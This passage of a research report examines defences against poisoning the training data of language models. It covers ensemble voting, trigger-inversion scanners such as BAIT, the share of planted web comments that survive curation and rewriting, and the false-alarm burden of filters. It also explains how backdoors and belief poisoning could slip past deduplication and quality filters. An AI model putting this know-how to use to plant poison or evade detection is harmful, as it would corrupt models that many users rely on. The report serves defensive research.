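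Scores for individual examples may also miss the effect of a group. Li and colleagues calculated gradient scores for up to 512 clean and 512 poisoned examples per attack, using their knowledge of which ones were poisoned. For one attack, the scores had little relationship with any of TraceGuard's measures. Yet removing the examples TraceGuard selected reduced the attack's success rate from 34% to 1.6%, close to the 1.3% that resulted from removing all the poisoned examples.

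### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another defence limits the effect of any poison that gets through. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and has the models vote on every answer. Levine and Feizi published a version of this method in 2021. Which part a document goes into depends only on its content, so adding one document cannot move any of the others. A poisoned document can therefore change only one model's vote.

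If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, adding r poisoned documents cannot change the result as long as

n₁ − n₂ > 2r.

The factor of 2 is there because each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31. If 19 poisoned documents each changed one vote, the original answer would still win 51 to 50, but with 20 it could lose. Altering an existing document can change two votes, because the new version may belong in a different part.

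Unlike the filters, this method has a mathematical guarantee, which holds however well the attacker disguises the poison, but it requires many small models. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Each would train on about 499,000 documents of the example corpus, or roughly 500 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 25 million parameters, far smaller than the smallest one that Souly and colleagues trained. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

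The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned document can control a model, which is very pessimistic. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for their simple backdoor. If a developer split a corpus with 250 poisoned documents into three parts and trained a model on each, each part would contain about 83, which might be too few to implant the backdoor in any of the models. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a poisoner could respond by planting more documents.

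Voting also works better for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, than for language models, which can give the same correct answer in different words. The vote doesn't identify the poisoned documents either, although if one model's answers often differ from the rest, investigators could start with the part of the data it was trained on.

### Testing the finished model

TrojAI mostly addressed the case where an organisation receives a finished model and cannot see its training data. Screening the data was outside the programme's initial scope. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators including NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

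Some detectors examined the model's parameters for statistical anomalies. This is fast, but Reese and colleagues report that it works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, and much less well on large ones. The more successful approach was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off a backdoor. For an image classifier, the software looks for the smallest change that makes the model give the same wrong label to many different pictures, and repeats this for each label. If one label needs only a tiny change while the others need large ones, the model is suspect.

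Across 17 rounds of tests covering images, text, games and cybersecurity, trigger inversion achieved AUCs between 0.61 and 1.00. It assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Language models have an enormous number of possible triggers, so a scanner called BAIT searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each possible first word after a set of ordinary prompts. If the model continues with the same sentence regardless of the prompt, that sentence is probably a planted response.

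BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, and report an average AUC of 0.98. The best older methods, which were designed to find triggers, together averaged 0.61. BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's tests of language models.

These scores seem to conflict with Reese and colleagues' conclusion that large language models remain an unsolved security problem. The scores were probably high because the tests were relatively easy. The planted responses were fixed sentences, and the TrojAI round included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. A model that writes insecure code after a trigger, or that always favours one company, has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

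The programme also tested detectors on weaker backdoors. In a round on question answering, these lowered the submitted detectors' AUC only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors that had scored perfectly on the original models gave much more variable results on a set of models whose triggers worked less reliably. That experiment had only 12 models, but it shows that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weak ones.

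Finding a trigger does not prove that someone planted it. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which models develop by learning misleading patterns from ordinary data, such as an association between cows and grass. These are still worth finding because an attacker can exploit them. Image investigators likewise cannot assume fraud when they find a duplicated figure, because it may be an honest mistake.

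The compute needed to test a finished model depends on the model rather than the size of its training corpus, so this approach could be practical after pretraining. The TrojAI language models do not show that it is, because their makers added the backdoors by fine-tuning an existing 7-billion-parameter model. Poison made up 1% or 2% of the fine-tuning data for the models trained for that round. After a positive result, the curator would still have to find the documents responsible.

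### Poison made for the test

In all these tests, the researchers created the poison themselves. Developers of image-forensics tools can also test on real cases. Nandi and Natarajan, for example, used published figures, and Cardenuto and colleagues used suspected paper-mill articles.

The advantage of artificial poison is that researchers know where all of it is, so they can calculate recall exactly, which David could not do for *Toxicology Reports*. But they can measure recall only for the attacks they chose to include. Image investigators learned from real cases to search across papers as well as within them, while developers of poison filters have no comparable record of real attacks.

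A match between two images is also easier to check than a poison filter's decision. If TraceGuard removes a captioned photograph, the photograph may have no visible flaw, and the only firm test is to train models with and without the suspect group of examples. This is feasible for a small fine-tuning dataset but very expensive for pretraining.

TrojAI is a good example for better tests to follow, because an independent body created the backdoors and kept the test models hidden. In a similar contest for training data, one group could plant poisoned examples in a large open corpus, at rates close to one in a million, while others tried to find them. The organisers could include some corpora with no poison to identify filters that always remove something.

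They could also add real material, such as known articles from the Pravda network or the faulty code that the Poison Fountain project supplies to AI crawlers. This would show whether a filter can detect material its developers did not make, although detecting it would not prove that the filter can prevent harm.

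## Do ordinary filtering and duplicate removal catch poison?

Based on estimates from Graf and colleagues, ordinary curation would remove about 96% of poisoned comments planted on web pages. But it would also remove about 95% of genuine comments, so poison would be nearly as common among comments in the finished corpus as among comments on the web.

Developers filter data and remove duplicates to improve a model's performance and to avoid training on the same text too often. Neither step checks whether a statement is true. Duplicate removal finds repeated material, which image investigators also look for, but most developers delete the copies without recording where they were.

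### How 252.6 billion pages became 9.7 billion

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes Dolma 3 and the language models trained on it, gives counts for most steps. The developers began with 104 releases of Common Crawl, extracted the text and then reduced the collection as follows:

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language classifier | Pages from blocked addresses, pages of unsuitable length, repetitive or symbol-heavy text, common spam phrases, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
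| Exact duplicate removal | Identical documents | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Documents that differ only slightly, for instance in their headers | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated-passage removal | Long passages that recur within or between documents | 9.7 billion |

One classifier then sorts the remaining pages into 24 topics, and another scores their quality. The quality classifier's good training examples included chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, and its bad examples were ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer, even if the answer is wrong. In one of Graf and colleagues' tests, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic.

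A high score can also give a page more influence. *Olmo 3* gives an example of discarding the worst 40% of pages and repeating the best 5% seven times. A model would train seven times on any poisoned page in that top 5%.

Commercial developers may do more than this, but outsiders can't tell. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering as a safety measure, notes that several leading companies have mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the results.

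### How software finds copies

The simplest method of duplicate removal uses a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short number. Identical documents always produce the same number, so software can find exact copies by sorting the numbers. But changing a single comma produces a different number.

To find near-duplicates, most developers use MinHash. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they applied it to FineWeb:

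1. **Split the text.** The software lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two combined.
2. **Keep the smallest hash.** It hashes every sequence and keeps only the smallest result for each document. Any of the sequences is equally likely to have the smallest hash, so the two documents have the same result with probability s.
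3. **Repeat.** It does this with 112 different hash functions.
4. **Compare in bands.** It divides the 112 results into 14 bands of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 results agree in at least one band.

With b bands of r hashes, all the results in a given band agree with probability sʳ. The probability that at least one band agrees is therefore

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

Two documents that are 75% alike have about a 77% chance of matching (0.75⁸ is about 0.10, and 1 − 0.90¹⁴ is about 0.77). The chance is only about 5% for documents that are 50% alike and 98.8% for those that are 85% alike.

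More hashes give a sharper cut-off. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a version with 9,000 hashes per document, which Penedo and colleagues describe as arranged in 450 bands of 20. With that arrangement, documents that are 75% alike would match about 76% of the time, but those 50% alike would match only 0.04% of the time. This version uses 80 times as many hashes as FineWeb's.

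Software can compare pictures using a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. One common version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, giving 64 yes-or-no answers. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes few of these answers, but cropping or flipping it can change many. The keypoint methods used on scientific figures work better on cropped pictures because they can match part of a picture.

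Even a method meant to catch altered copies can miss them. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a study of coordinated accounts, set a distance below which two images counted as the same and tested it on 618 labelled pairs, including 106 exact duplicates and 36 near-duplicates. Recall was 0.64 for the exact duplicates and 0.48 for both groups together. Both figures correspond to about 68 detected pairs, so the method apparently found almost none of the near-duplicates.

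Two texts can also make the same point in different words. Software looks for such pairs by comparing embeddings, which are learned representations that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *D4* (2023) cites earlier work in which an embedding method called SemDeDup performed about as well as a thorough MinHash search on one web corpus.

However, matching by meaning can also group texts that aren't duplicates. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), which examined accounts that spread misinformation in India, found that looser clustering grouped many posts that merely shared a subject. With a strict distance limit, all 200 clusters that the researchers checked by hand contained only duplicates. Looser clustering would detect belief poisoning poorly, because it would group planted comments with sincere ones.

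### What would happen to a planted comment

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a corpus, using saved pages to avoid disturbing live websites. They searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release for comment sections and replaced existing comments with test comments averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools that Dolma 3's developers published.

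| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages still left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5%, so the overall estimate is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) This is the chance that someone could plant a comment on a randomly chosen page from the crawl and have it reach the corpus. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus.

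Whether a page passes the filters depends mainly on the content around the comment. Pages with their original comments passed the last three stages 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference from pages with test comments significant. They also had an AI model revise the test comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly.

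The language filters offer even less protection than they appear to in the table. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual companion to FineWeb, reports that about 40% of Common Crawl's pages are in English. The 40.4% that passed is therefore probably just the English share of the sample. Without the language-filtering stage, roughly one planted comment in ten would get through.

The 3.4% may be too high because it counts every page with comments. In a larger count of such pages, also by Graf and colleagues, only 23% had a form that accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall estimate to about 0.03%, and moderators would delete some of the comments.

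Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, but their 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, someone who reached every comment section could affect roughly 2.4% of the finished corpus. Nobody is likely to reach them all, but the poisoned share of a corpus could still exceed 0.13%.

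Removing duplicate documents did not affect whether the comments survived. This is unsurprising, because the comments were short and the pages around them were different. If two 1,000-word pages share only a 37-word comment, they have 33 five-word sequences in common out of about 1,960, so s is about 1.7%. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that MinHash would match them is about one in ten trillion. Dolma 3's search for repeated passages can find shared text inside different pages, but only if the passage is at least 500 bytes, roughly twice the length of these comments.

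A small sample can also fail to show what duplicate removal does to a full corpus. Penedo and colleagues simulated a collection with 100 copies of every document, and almost every document in a random sample of a billion tokens appeared to be unique. On the full corpus, duplicate removal would at least delete repeated crawls of the same poisoned page.

Text extraction does seem to keep poison placed in advertisements out of the training data entirely. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text from advertisers. Advertising networks fill these slots only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them. Even when the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, the extracted text contained nothing written by an advertiser.

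Ordinary filtering also makes backdoors harder to plant. A backdoor's success seems to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the corpus, and removing 96% of planted comments cuts that number by a factor of 25. But developers may decide to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the usual rule-based cleaning left only 13% of the data, and that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. A developer who kept more of that text would probably also let in more planted documents.

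### Rewriting and later training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked how much of the planted text remained.

| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
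|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| An unsafe answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| An unsafe answer after a trigger | The unsafe content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed most of the text that looked out of place and kept most of what read normally. It could therefore be a useful defence against backdoors with unusual triggers, but a weak one against belief poisoning. If rewriting removes the trigger but leaves the unsafe answer, training on the page can no longer create the backdoor, though it might still make the model give unsafe answers.

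Rewriting could also make a campaign harder to find, because identical comments may come out worded differently. Curators who want to search for repeated passages should do so before rewriting.

Instruction tuning removed most of the poison's effect on the largest model, but less of it on smaller ones. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift towards the attacker's chosen company. When the planted comments had no labels marking the question and answer, the largest model's shift disappeared. Each score came from 20 test questions per pair of companies, so a remaining difference of 2 or 3 points could be chance.

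These results are encouraging for simple product claims, but they may not apply to backdoors. In the experiments on AI agents described earlier, a backdoor planted with enough poison during pretraining still worked on some prompts after all the later training.

### Deleting copies or investigating them

When developers find the same page on two websites, they usually keep one copy and delete the other, whereas an image investigator who finds the same band in two figures asks the authors why it is there. FineWeb's developers keep a random document from each cluster of duplicates. The published dataset gives each document's web address and crawl date, but has no field for the copies they deleted. *Olmo 3* acknowledges that removing duplicates discards the information provided by the number of copies.

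The choice of which copy to keep can also destroy evidence. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing crawls of the same page over time and treating newly added user comments as riskier. But Dolma 3's developers keep only the most recent document in each cluster of near-duplicates. If someone added a comment between two crawls, the developers would keep the version with the comment and delete the earlier one that shows the comment was new.

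In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues, who invented this kind of clustering, suggested other uses for the clusters, such as running a "Lost and Found" service and identifying violations of intellectual property rights. Both uses require a record of where the copies are.

Some newer methods make such a record harder to keep. One is the Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether a passage has probably appeared before, but not where. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that a Bloom filter worked as well as exact matching, MinHash and a search for repeated passages combined.

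A few projects do keep records of duplicates. FineWeb2's developers save the size of each cluster. The pipeline behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster's identifier and size. Penedo and colleagues also mention that RedPajama v2's developers published the duplicates with labels identifying them.

But developers tend to see repetition as a sign of quality. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) counts how many source datasets contain a version of the same document and treats a high count as evidence that the document is good. Penedo and colleagues found evidence for this view when they removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl releases, which deleted about 90% of one of the oldest. Models trained on the remaining 10% did worse than models trained on the deleted text, and the remaining text contained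 more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

*FineWeb2* found that, in most of the languages checked, its filters removed unusually large shares of both the pages with no copies and the pages with the most copies. Its developers therefore took pages from the groups in between, where the filters removed the smallest shares, and repeated them up to ten times. A campaign that published a moderate number of near-identical pages could benefit from this rule.

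Identical specks of dust in images from separate experiments are suspicious, but web data often contains innocent duplicates because people copy useful pages and crawlers return to them. The size of a cluster of duplicates is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. Curators would learn more from which sites the copies appeared on and when.

### Could a log of repeated passages expose a campaign?

Curators could log every repeated passage, with the sites and dates on which it appeared, before deleting anything. Nobody appears to have tested this on poisoned training data.

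Storage would not be a serious obstacle. Suppose software hashes every run of ten consecutive words and keeps only the hashes that are divisible by 10. This choice depends only on the words, so the software keeps the same hashes wherever a passage appears. A 37-word comment has 28 such runs, and the chance of keeping at least one hash is 1 − 0.9²⁸, or about 95%. At 750 words per document, a log of the example corpus would have about 19 billion entries. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 300 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

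It would be better to log the raw crawl. If only 4% of planted comments survive curation, the crawl should contain about 25 for every one that reaches the finished corpus, so a campaign would be much easier to see there. Dolma 3's developers started with 26 times as many documents as they kept. At that ratio, the log for the example corpus would grow to about 8 terabytes, which is still manageable.

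Repetition is hard to use as a sign of poisoning because much of it is innocent. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork found in *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages* that 29.2% of 150 million web pages were very similar to another page and 22.2% were virtually identical to one. Pages with no near-duplicate also often contain borrowed text. RefinedWeb's developers found many licences that differed only in the names they mentioned.

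The closest thing to a test of the proposal is a search for spam. In *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (2005), the same three researchers examined one collection of 151 million pages and another of 96 million. They first removed near-duplicate pages, then sampled up to 84 five-word phrases from each remaining page and counted how many also occurred on at least four other pages. Over 90% of pages in both collections had at least one such phrase. The most common phrases were number sequences, menus and copyright notices. The most common phrase from machine-generated spam ranked 36th.

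Fetterly and colleagues had better results when they averaged the counts over whole websites. A German spam operation that they had previously found by chance stood out, because most of its pages shared 50 to 80 of their 84 sampled phrases with other pages. They then inspected the 15 largest sites whose pages consistently contained many common phrases. Three were plainly spam, including the German one, and three were pornographic. The other nine were a weather service and sites that build their pages from databases. They concluded that their technique for tracing copied phrases "does not distinguish legitimate from inappropriate uses".

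The German operation also shows why it is hard to tell whether sites are unrelated. Its roughly one million pages appeared under 116,654 host names but all came from a single internet address, so anyone counting only host names would have mistaken one operator for many.

Even a campaign correctly identified from a log may be legitimate. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US regulations, used MinHash to find organised campaigns. The largest cluster contained about 98,000 essentially identical comments on a review of national monuments. Such a campaign may just be many people signing the same letter.

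Curators could reduce false leads by giving common passages less weight. Researchers who look for coordinated accounts already do this. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) reduces the influence of items that many users share, such as viral hashtags, and discards weak links between accounts. Curators could similarly ignore passages that have circulated for years and concentrate on those that appeared on many separately run sites within a few weeks, mostly in comment sections. News quotations and popular jokes would still meet some of these criteria, so a person would have to check the results.

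Researchers could test the proposal without putting anything on the web by inserting known comments into a private copy of a crawl and checking how high the log ranks them among innocent passages. The Pravda network would provide a more realistic test, and investigators already have a list of its sites. If its articles share passages, a useful log should lead a curator to the network without that list.

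Comments with unique wording would not appear in the log. A backdoor needs the same trigger in all its poisoned documents, but a trigger can be much shorter than ten words. Searching for shorter phrases would return far more innocent matches, since Fetterly and colleagues found tens of millions of five-word phrases that each occurred in only five documents. The log may be more useful for following up a case than for finding the first one, because a curator who has found one planted comment could look up every other page with the same passage.

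## How many false alarms follow when poison is rare, and who can review them?

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad items and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Bik and colleagues found duplicated images in 3.8% of papers. If a journal had the same rate, about 79% of the detector's alerts would be correct. In the example corpus, where one document in a million is poisoned, the same detector would raise about 2.5 million false alarms and about 238 correct ones.

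Nobody could investigate 2.5 million documents as carefully as a journal investigates a figure. But a curator may not need to, because deleting them all would shrink the corpus by only 1%.

### How precision depends on the base rate

If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the base rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that the detector flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags at all. With r = 0.95 and f = 0.01, the results are:

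| | Journal papers | Example corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 250 million |
| Base rate | 3.8% | 0.0001% |
| Bad items flagged | 361 | 238 |
| Good items flagged | 96 | 2.5 million |
| Precision | 79% | 0.0095%, or about 1 in 10,500 |

For half of the alerts in the example corpus to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million. Li and colleagues' filter for captioned images had an average recall of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At those rates, it would flag 246 of the 250 poisoned documents and 13.5 million harmless ones. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which presents a detector for databases that a model searches, warns of the same effect when attacks are rare.

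A flag multiplies the odds that an item is bad by r/f, which is 95 here. If r/f is below 1, a flagged item is less likely than average to be bad.

This can happen with ordinary quality filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran the DCLM corpus's quality classifier on text from the Poison Fountain project. The classifier would have kept 42.6% of the poison but only 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. As a poison detector, it would have a recall of 57.4% and a false-positive rate of 88.8%, so r/f is about 0.65. Used alone, it would make this kind of poison nearly four times as common in the remaining text.

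### What a second check adds

A second check helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it had the same error rates, it would then wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless documents that the first check had flagged. In the example corpus, repeated independent checks would give these results:

| Checks that a document must fail | Poisoned documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
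|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 2,500,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 226 | 25,000 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 214 | 250 | 46% |
| 4 | 204 | 2 or 3 | 99% |

Each extra check also misses 5% of the poison it examines. A journal would need only a second check to raise precision from 79% to 99.7%.

Real checks often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in language models that had to judge which of two responses was better. They gave five small open models two different prompts each, making ten judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much independent evidence as

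n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5.

More accurate models shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

If two poison detectors each had a false-positive rate of f and their false alarms had a correlation of ρ, both would wrongly flag a harmless document with probability

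f² + ρf(1 − f).

With f = 0.01 and ρ = 0.56, this is 0.56%, so 1.4 million harmless documents in the example corpus would fail both checks, compared with 25,000 if the checks were independent. If the ratio of 7.7 carried over instead of the correlation, the number would be about 190,000. Neither figure is a forecast, because Hossain and colleagues did not study poison.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were almost as correlated with one another (0.42) as three of Google's Gemini models were (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07. However, the small models were much less accurate, and a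 vote among all 11 models was right slightly less often than a vote among the three leading ones.

### A year of staged checks at one publisher

*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes how the American Society for Microbiology tested a sequence of checks on real manuscripts. Since 2013, the society's image specialists had inspected accepted manuscripts for splicing and selective retouching, but they could not reliably find duplicated images unless a reviewer, an editor or an outside investigator pointed them out.

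The society first tried Imagetwin for a month at one journal, *Microbiology Spectrum*, and found duplications in 16 accepted manuscripts. One team of authors had to repeat an entire experiment, and the journal revoked its acceptance of another manuscript. The society then ran a pilot at all 15 of its journals from March 2023 to March 2024, with four steps:

1. **Software.** Imagetwin searched each manuscript's blots, microscope pictures and photographs for duplicates. It could not handle graphs or drawings.
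2. **Visual inspection.** An image specialist looked at the matches and dismissed false ones.
3. **Pixel subtraction.** The specialist subtracted one image from the other in Photoshop. Only matches that held up in all three steps went into a report.
4. **A request to the authors.** The ethics staff asked for an explanation and, when necessary, the original data. The manuscript could not go ahead until the authors had resolved the problem.

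Of the 2,627 manuscripts screened, 410 had image problems. Of these, 248 had duplications, 125 had undisclosed splicing and 37 had uneven enhancement. About 13 of the duplications involved an image from an earlier article.

Most of the duplications had innocent causes. Authors had left a placeholder image in a figure, reused a control image without saying so, or put files in mislabelled folders. They usually corrected the figure or disclosed the reuse. Only 12 cases required consulting editors. In three of these, the authors had to run new experiments, and in another three they could substitute data from repeat experiments they had already done. The journals revoked acceptance in the other six.

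The society reports a duplication rate of 3.9%, or 248 of all 6,416 accepted manuscripts. It compares this with Bik's 3.8% and concludes that duplication has not become more common. But Imagetwin screened only the manuscripts with suitable images, and 248 is 9.4% of those. That is the closer comparison, because Bik's survey also covered only papers likely to contain such images. The higher rate still doesn't show that duplication has increased, because the society used software and counted undisclosed reuse of control images, some of which Bik and colleagues would have considered legitimate.

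The society does not report how many matches the specialist dismissed, so the pilot doesn't show Imagetwin's precision. The first three steps all examine the same two images, so they can establish that the images match but not why. The last step uses the authors' explanation and original data, which are a different kind of evidence, so it won't necessarily repeat a mistake from the earlier steps.

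Resolving a problem before publication took an average of 1.5 hours of staff time, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. Because the 10 hours is a maximum, the typical saving is probably less than 8.5 hours. A duplication took about 14 emails to resolve, and a complicated case as many as 42. At 1.5 hours each, the 410 cases would have taken about 615 hours.

After the pilot, the society moved the screening to the revision stage so editors could reject a manuscript before promising to publish it. FEBS Press made a similar change in 2023, according to *Serving the scientific community*, and now checks images while reviewers read the revised manuscript.

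### Discarding instead of accusing

At 1.5 hours each, resolving every false alarm in the example corpus would take one person about 2,200 years. A journal has to do this kind of work because a flag may lead to an accusation. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) warns that wrongly flagging a sound clinical trial can delay useful evidence, waste reviewers' time and damage reputations. It recommends using automated checks to decide which studies people should examine first, and never as verdicts.

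Investigators may therefore prefer to miss some fraud. For example, Acuna and colleagues scanned 760,000 articles using a strict threshold to save reviewers' time.

A curator can instead delete documents without proving anything about them. Deleting everything that the example detector flagged would leave only 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents, far below the 100 that were too few for Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor. For this decision, the curator needs to know what share of the poison the detector would miss (1 − r) and what share of the good data it would remove (f), and precision hardly matters.

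This makes even an imprecise filter attractive, if its recall stays high. At the average rates Li and colleagues measured, the filter would leave 4 poisoned documents and remove 5.4% of the harmless ones. But no one has shown that a filter can find 95% of the poison when poison is this rare.

A curator needs better evidence to put a website on a public list of poisoners than to leave its pages out of a corpus. If the publisher is innocent, the listing could harm it, while the exclusion would do little damage.

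### What deletion costs

Losing a small, random part of a large corpus probably matters little. *CleanBase* (2026), which presents a filter for databases that a model searches, found that wrongly removing documents can have a negligible effect if others contain the same information. Even fairly large losses can do little harm in pretraining. To keep a model from learning about biological threats, *Deep Ignorance* removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list, 8.42% of the total. It repeated some of the remaining text to replace what was lost and found no decline in unrelated abilities.

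Some filters remove much more. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web data, reports that a standard set of filters cut the text by 44.8%, although models trained on the rest did better on average. FLUX's developers prefer to delete bad lines and keep the rest of the page. To deal with planted comments, curators could try deleting a suspicious comment but keeping the article above it.

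Filters rarely remove documents at random, however. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a blocklist used to filter C4, a common training corpus. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in English associated with Hispanic writers, compared with 6.2% in English associated with White writers.

Newer filters can have the same problem. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

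Both studies identified dialects with software that makes many mistakes on web pages. When native speakers checked C4 texts that the software had labelled African American Language, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some of the extra deletions may therefore have been junk, so the true gap between dialects is uncertain.

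A text's subject and origin can also affect how filters treat it. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites evidence that the quality filter for GPT-3 favoured writing from larger, wealthier and urban schools. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people.

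Two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged. This probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the team deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

These filters target offensive or low-quality text, but a poison detector that looks for unusual writing could have similar effects. An average false-positive rate would not reveal them. If 250,000 documents in the example corpus were in one dialect and the filter removed 42% of them, the whole corpus would shrink by only 0.04%. Curators should therefore measure false positives separately by dialect, topic and source.

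Uneven deletion could even help a poisoner by removing reliable pages that would otherwise dilute a false claim, though no one has tested this.

### What it would cost to review the alerts

Reviewing the alerts could save some of the good documents. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for high-volume work, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Anthropic halves both prices for non-urgent batches. OpenAI lists the same standard prices for GPT-6 Luna.

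A classifier can cost even less because it returns probabilities instead of writing text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Perplexity's Decider, a classifier that costs $0.02 per million input tokens.

The estimates below assume 1,000 tokens per document, 500 tokens of instructions and, for the Claude models, 200 tokens of output at batch prices. They also assume that a person takes one minute per document and earns $25 an hour.

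| Reviewer | 2.5 million alerts | All 250 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | $75 | $7,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $310 | $31,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| A person | $1 million | $104 million |

A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more, because it would write more tokens. Even so, a small model could read the whole example corpus for less than many people's annual salary. Using Haiku to read the 9.7 billion web pages that remain in Dolma 3 after cleaning would cost about $1.2 million.

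*Deep Ignorance* shows that a staged review can work on a real corpus, although its filter looked for a topic, which is easier to recognise than poison. A keyword list cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents, leaving the rest for a small classifier. The developers estimate that this classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

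Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than price. The language-model judge that Furukawa and Oprea tested on poisoned mathematics examples did no better than chance, so running it on more documents would not have helped. Sending difficult cases to a stronger model may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Decider and a similar classifier, Jev, with language models on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. In the cases where each classifier was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated 86.5% of Decider's wrong answers and 96% of Jev's. They would have repeated about half if their errors had been independent of the classifiers' errors.

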